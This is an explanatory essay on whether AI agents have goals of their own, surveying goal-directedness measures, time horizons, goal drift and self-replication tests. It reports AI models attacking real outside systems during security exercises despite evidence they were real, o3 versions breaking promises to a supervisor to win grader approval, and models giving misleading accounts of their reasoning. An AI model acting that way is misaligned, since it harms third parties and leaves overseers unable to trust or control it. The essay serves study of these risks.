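A language model by itself receives text, produces more text and stops. Developers turn it into an agent by surrounding it with ordinary software called a scaffold. Suppose a person asks an agent to repair a faulty program. The scaffold passes the instruction to the model, along with a list of tools for tasks such as reading a file or running a test. The model writes out its reasoning and names an action. The scaffold carries out the action and adds the result to the text, which the model uses to choose its next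 action. The loop continues until the model signals that the job is finished or the agent reaches a limit on time or text.

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so on long jobs the scaffold usually lets it save notes and read them later. Developers can also add a scheduler, a program that starts other programs at set times. The scheduler might restart the agent every morning with the same instruction and the previous day's notes.

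*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) recounts that agents became popular in reinforcement learning because programmers could give them separate goals and objective functions. A language-model agent's goal is usually a few sentences of instruction that anyone can write. But the agent's habits also come from the model's training, and developers do not choose all of those habits.

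### Goals

Language-model agents have goals in the strong sense to some extent. If a coding agent's repair fails a test, the agent will usually try a different one. It is harder to tell how much of its ability an agent uses to pursue the goal.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, defined goal-directedness as a model's "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal". They measured it as

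GD = (actual score − random score) / (full-effort score − random score).

The full-effort score is an estimate of how well the model would do if it used all its relevant ability. Suppose random choices produce a tower 15 cm high on average, full effort would produce one of 18 cm, and the model builds one of 17 cm. Its goal-directedness is two-thirds. A model that is bad at measuring can still score 1 if it uses all the ability it has.

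The tasks involved three to five simulated blocks whose heights the model could measure only roughly. In one task, the model had to build the highest possible tower from two blocks, which required measuring each block several times. The researchers separately tested how well the model could estimate a single block's height, and used its errors to calculate the score it would get with full effort. They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, often because they took too few measurements when measuring was only one step in a larger task. Prompts urging them to try harder helped only somewhat.

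These models are now old and the tasks were short, so the scores are a poor guide to the agents of late 2026. The definition also covers only assigned goals, so a model could score 1 on every task and still have no aim of its own.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, also looked inside the model. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, navigate simple mazes. When a locked door blocked the route, the agent fetched the key first and reached the goal in every run, so it could handle an instrumental goal. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three-quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key.

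Arghal and colleagues also used probes, small programs designed to read information from a model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the maze, including the agent's position and the goal's location, as well as several planned moves. The agent's actions were broadly consistent with what the probes found. This is some evidence of intent in the weak sense, although for a very simple aim. They caution that there is still "no established methodology for reliably attributing goals to agentic systems".

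### Long tasks and lasting goals

The best-known measure of how agents cope with long tasks is the time horizon, which METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs an agent on the same tasks, and fits a curve to the agent's successes and failures:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here p is the agent's chance of success, t is the time the task takes people, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon h is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. If h is 40 hours and b is 1, the agent has an 80% chance on a 10-hour task and a 20% chance on a 160-hour task.

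METR published its latest update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), on 20 November 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length, called the time horizon, is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. In August 2025, METR measured GPT-5's time horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. If the trend continued, the time horizon would reach a working year of 2,000 hours in about 20 months.

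The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the individual estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the spread between people would raise or lower the time horizons by a factor of 2.3, so a 40-hour estimate could mean anything from about 17 to 92 hours.

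METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon measures a task's difficulty, and that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A week-long time horizon therefore does not mean that an agent pursues a goal for a week. The measure still has some bearing on the claim, because METR does not count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. To succeed, an agent has to keep track of its goal through many steps that depend on one another, but it does not have to plan over months, which the strong reading of "long-term" requires.

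The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests agents on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and graphic design. An agent's score is the share of its finished work that human reviewers judge to be at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% at launch. By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, according to DoNews' *Claude Fable 5远程劳动自动化率达16.1%创纪录* (2026). Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November and described improvements in coding, reasoning and vision in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

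A rise from 2.5% to 16.1% in eight months is hard to reconcile with the 2016 panel's expectation of mostly gradual progress. It is much weaker evidence about whether machines have long-term goals of their own, since a client defines each project and the agent's work ends with delivery. Agents also do worse where nobody can specify success in advance. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations for its researchers, who considered none of them useful. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. An agent that chose and revised its own long-term goals would need a good deal of the judgement these tasks require.

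Arike and colleagues' *Technical Report* (2025) examines goal drift, an agent's gradual departure from its assigned goal. The researchers gave each agent a goal in its instructions and then exposed it to competing objectives, in runs of more than 100,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted so little that they considered their test too simple for the best models and recommended longer, more complex tasks.

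Longer runs caused trouble at first. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson had agents run a simulated vending machine, with stock to order, prices to set and a daily fee to pay. The better models usually made a profit, but every model had runs in which it made a mistake, such as forgetting an order or misreading a delivery date, and never recovered. A later version, Vending-Bench 2, covers a simulated year, and leading models have finished it in profit. Running a business for a simulated year is closer to pursuing a long-term goal than anything AlphaGo did, although a simulated year passes far faster than a real one.

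More recent evidence on drift comes from four incidents in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into outside computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. The runs involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work. Anthropic reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that the models never deviated from trying to solve the exercises it had given them. Goal drift therefore did not cause the harm, and the models' persistence made it worse.

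### Keeping going without people

An agent with a scheduler and a stored instruction can easily have a self-sustaining goal in the weak sense. A person writes the instruction once, and the agent pursues it until someone cancels it or the money for computing runs out. Unlike a thermostat, the agent can try a new approach when the old one fails.

However, the scaffold, the software that runs the model in a loop, often sustains the goal. In some of the incidents, the models tried to stop. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task. If the scaffold keeps prompting a model to act after it has tried to give up, the model's persistence is poor evidence that it is attached to its goal.

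The strong sense requires the agent to secure what it needs to keep running. Claude Mythos 5 took a small step in that direction in one incident, when it needed a phone number to register an account. It looked for money online to pay for one, and found a free alternative when this failed. Looking for money was clearly an instrumental goal, and nobody had told the model to do it. But the money was for the exercise, and Anthropic was still providing and paying for the computers. The vending-machine agents did have to cover a daily fee from their earnings, but only in a simulation.

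An agent that maintained itself might also need to copy itself to new machines. In April 2025, the UK AI Security Institute tested models on the skills this would require, using a set of tasks called RepliBench. The institute found that the models succeeded at many of these skills but posed no credible threat of self-replication. Models have improved so much since then that the finding of no credible threat may be out of date.

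### Intent and the grader's approval

When developers train a model by reinforcement learning, an automatic grader often scores its answers. The developers hope the model will learn to do what they intended, but it might instead learn to aim for whatever the grader scores highly. As long as the intended behaviour gets high scores, nobody can tell these two aims apart by watching the model.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to separate them. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, and made two copies of each. They then trained both copies on invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other copy's documents, these preferences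 were reversed. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version's behaviour depended far more on what it believed the grader wanted. When the grader's wishes conflicted with its developers', it followed the grader's, and it often stated this choice in its written reasoning. This fits the weak sense of intent well, because knowing the model's aim is the best way to predict what it will do. It is also the best evidence here that training can produce an aim no developer chose.

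These rates may not apply to OpenAI's released models, because those models get safety training. Højmark and colleagues note that their method cannot show whether a model seeks approval for its own sake or as a means to a further goal, such as avoiding changes to itself. A model that seeks the grader's approval on each task need not care about anything after the task ends, so it could have intent without any long-term goal.

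### The incidents of 2026

Anthropic disclosed three of its four incidents on 30 July 2026, after reviewing more than 141,000 test runs. It had started the review when OpenAI reported that its own models had reached a real company's systems during testing, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). In each of Anthropic's cases, the model was told to retrieve secret information from a fictional target. It was also told that it had no internet access, but it did, because the test environment had been set up wrongly.

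Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures. Claude had kept calling the internet a simulation, and the company took this to mean that Claude believed it was one. In its September assessment, Anthropic withdrew that explanation and said it should not have relied on the model's own statements. It instead identified biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way favours carrying on, and recklessness, a readiness to keep working even when this could do harm.

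Anthropic tested its new explanation by rerunning the models from partway through the incidents with altered evidence. Clearer evidence that the systems were real did not meaningfully change what Claude Mythos 5 did, though the model more often acknowledged that it might cause real harm. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model continued much less often. A third, unreleased model had stopped as soon as it realised that its target was real, but it carried on in most of the reruns.

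Anthropic found no evidence "of goals beyond the assigned task". If that is right, the incidents are a small real-world example of the harm Russell warned of, and they are stronger evidence against the unstated premise behind the 2016 reassurance than against the claim about machines with goals of their own. But Anthropic was assessing its own products. It has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, with access to the transcripts and employees.

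The faults may also be getting less common. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, this time correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so it is hard to know how they would behave in a real case.

### Instructions, training or role-play

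A sceptic can accept all of this and still deny that any agent has intent of its own. On this view, the agents in the incidents attacked because their instructions called for it, and the o3 versions sought the grader's approval because training had rewarded that. A sceptic can also argue that a model trained on many stories about hackers and rogue machines may be imitating those characters.

These explanations lead to different predictions, so experiments can partly separate them. If instructions explain the behaviour, an agent should drop its aim when a person cancels or changes the instruction. Opus 4.7's response to the clues about authorisation fits this fairly well. If the agent is playing a part, its behaviour should change once it has good reason to think the situation is real. Mythos 5 is a mixed case, since it ignored strong evidence but not conclusive evidence. If training is responsible,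 the behaviour should grow or shrink across stages of training, as it did with o3.

To show that an agent had an aim of its own, researchers would need evidence that the same aim appeared under unrelated instructions, persisted after those instructions were cancelled, and led the agent to sacrifice some success at its assigned task. They could look for this by giving an agent a project lasting months, cancelling it partway through, and assigning a new one while leaving the loop and the agent's notes in place. If the agent kept returning to the old project at the expense of the new one, its current instructions could not easily explain that behavior. The agent's own account of its motives would not be enough, given how badly Claude's statements misled Anthropic in July. Probes like those in the maze study could help check whether the old aim was still guiding the agent's plans.

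A sceptic could still attribute such an aim to the model's training, and no experiment on agents would settle whether an aim that comes from training can be the agent's own.
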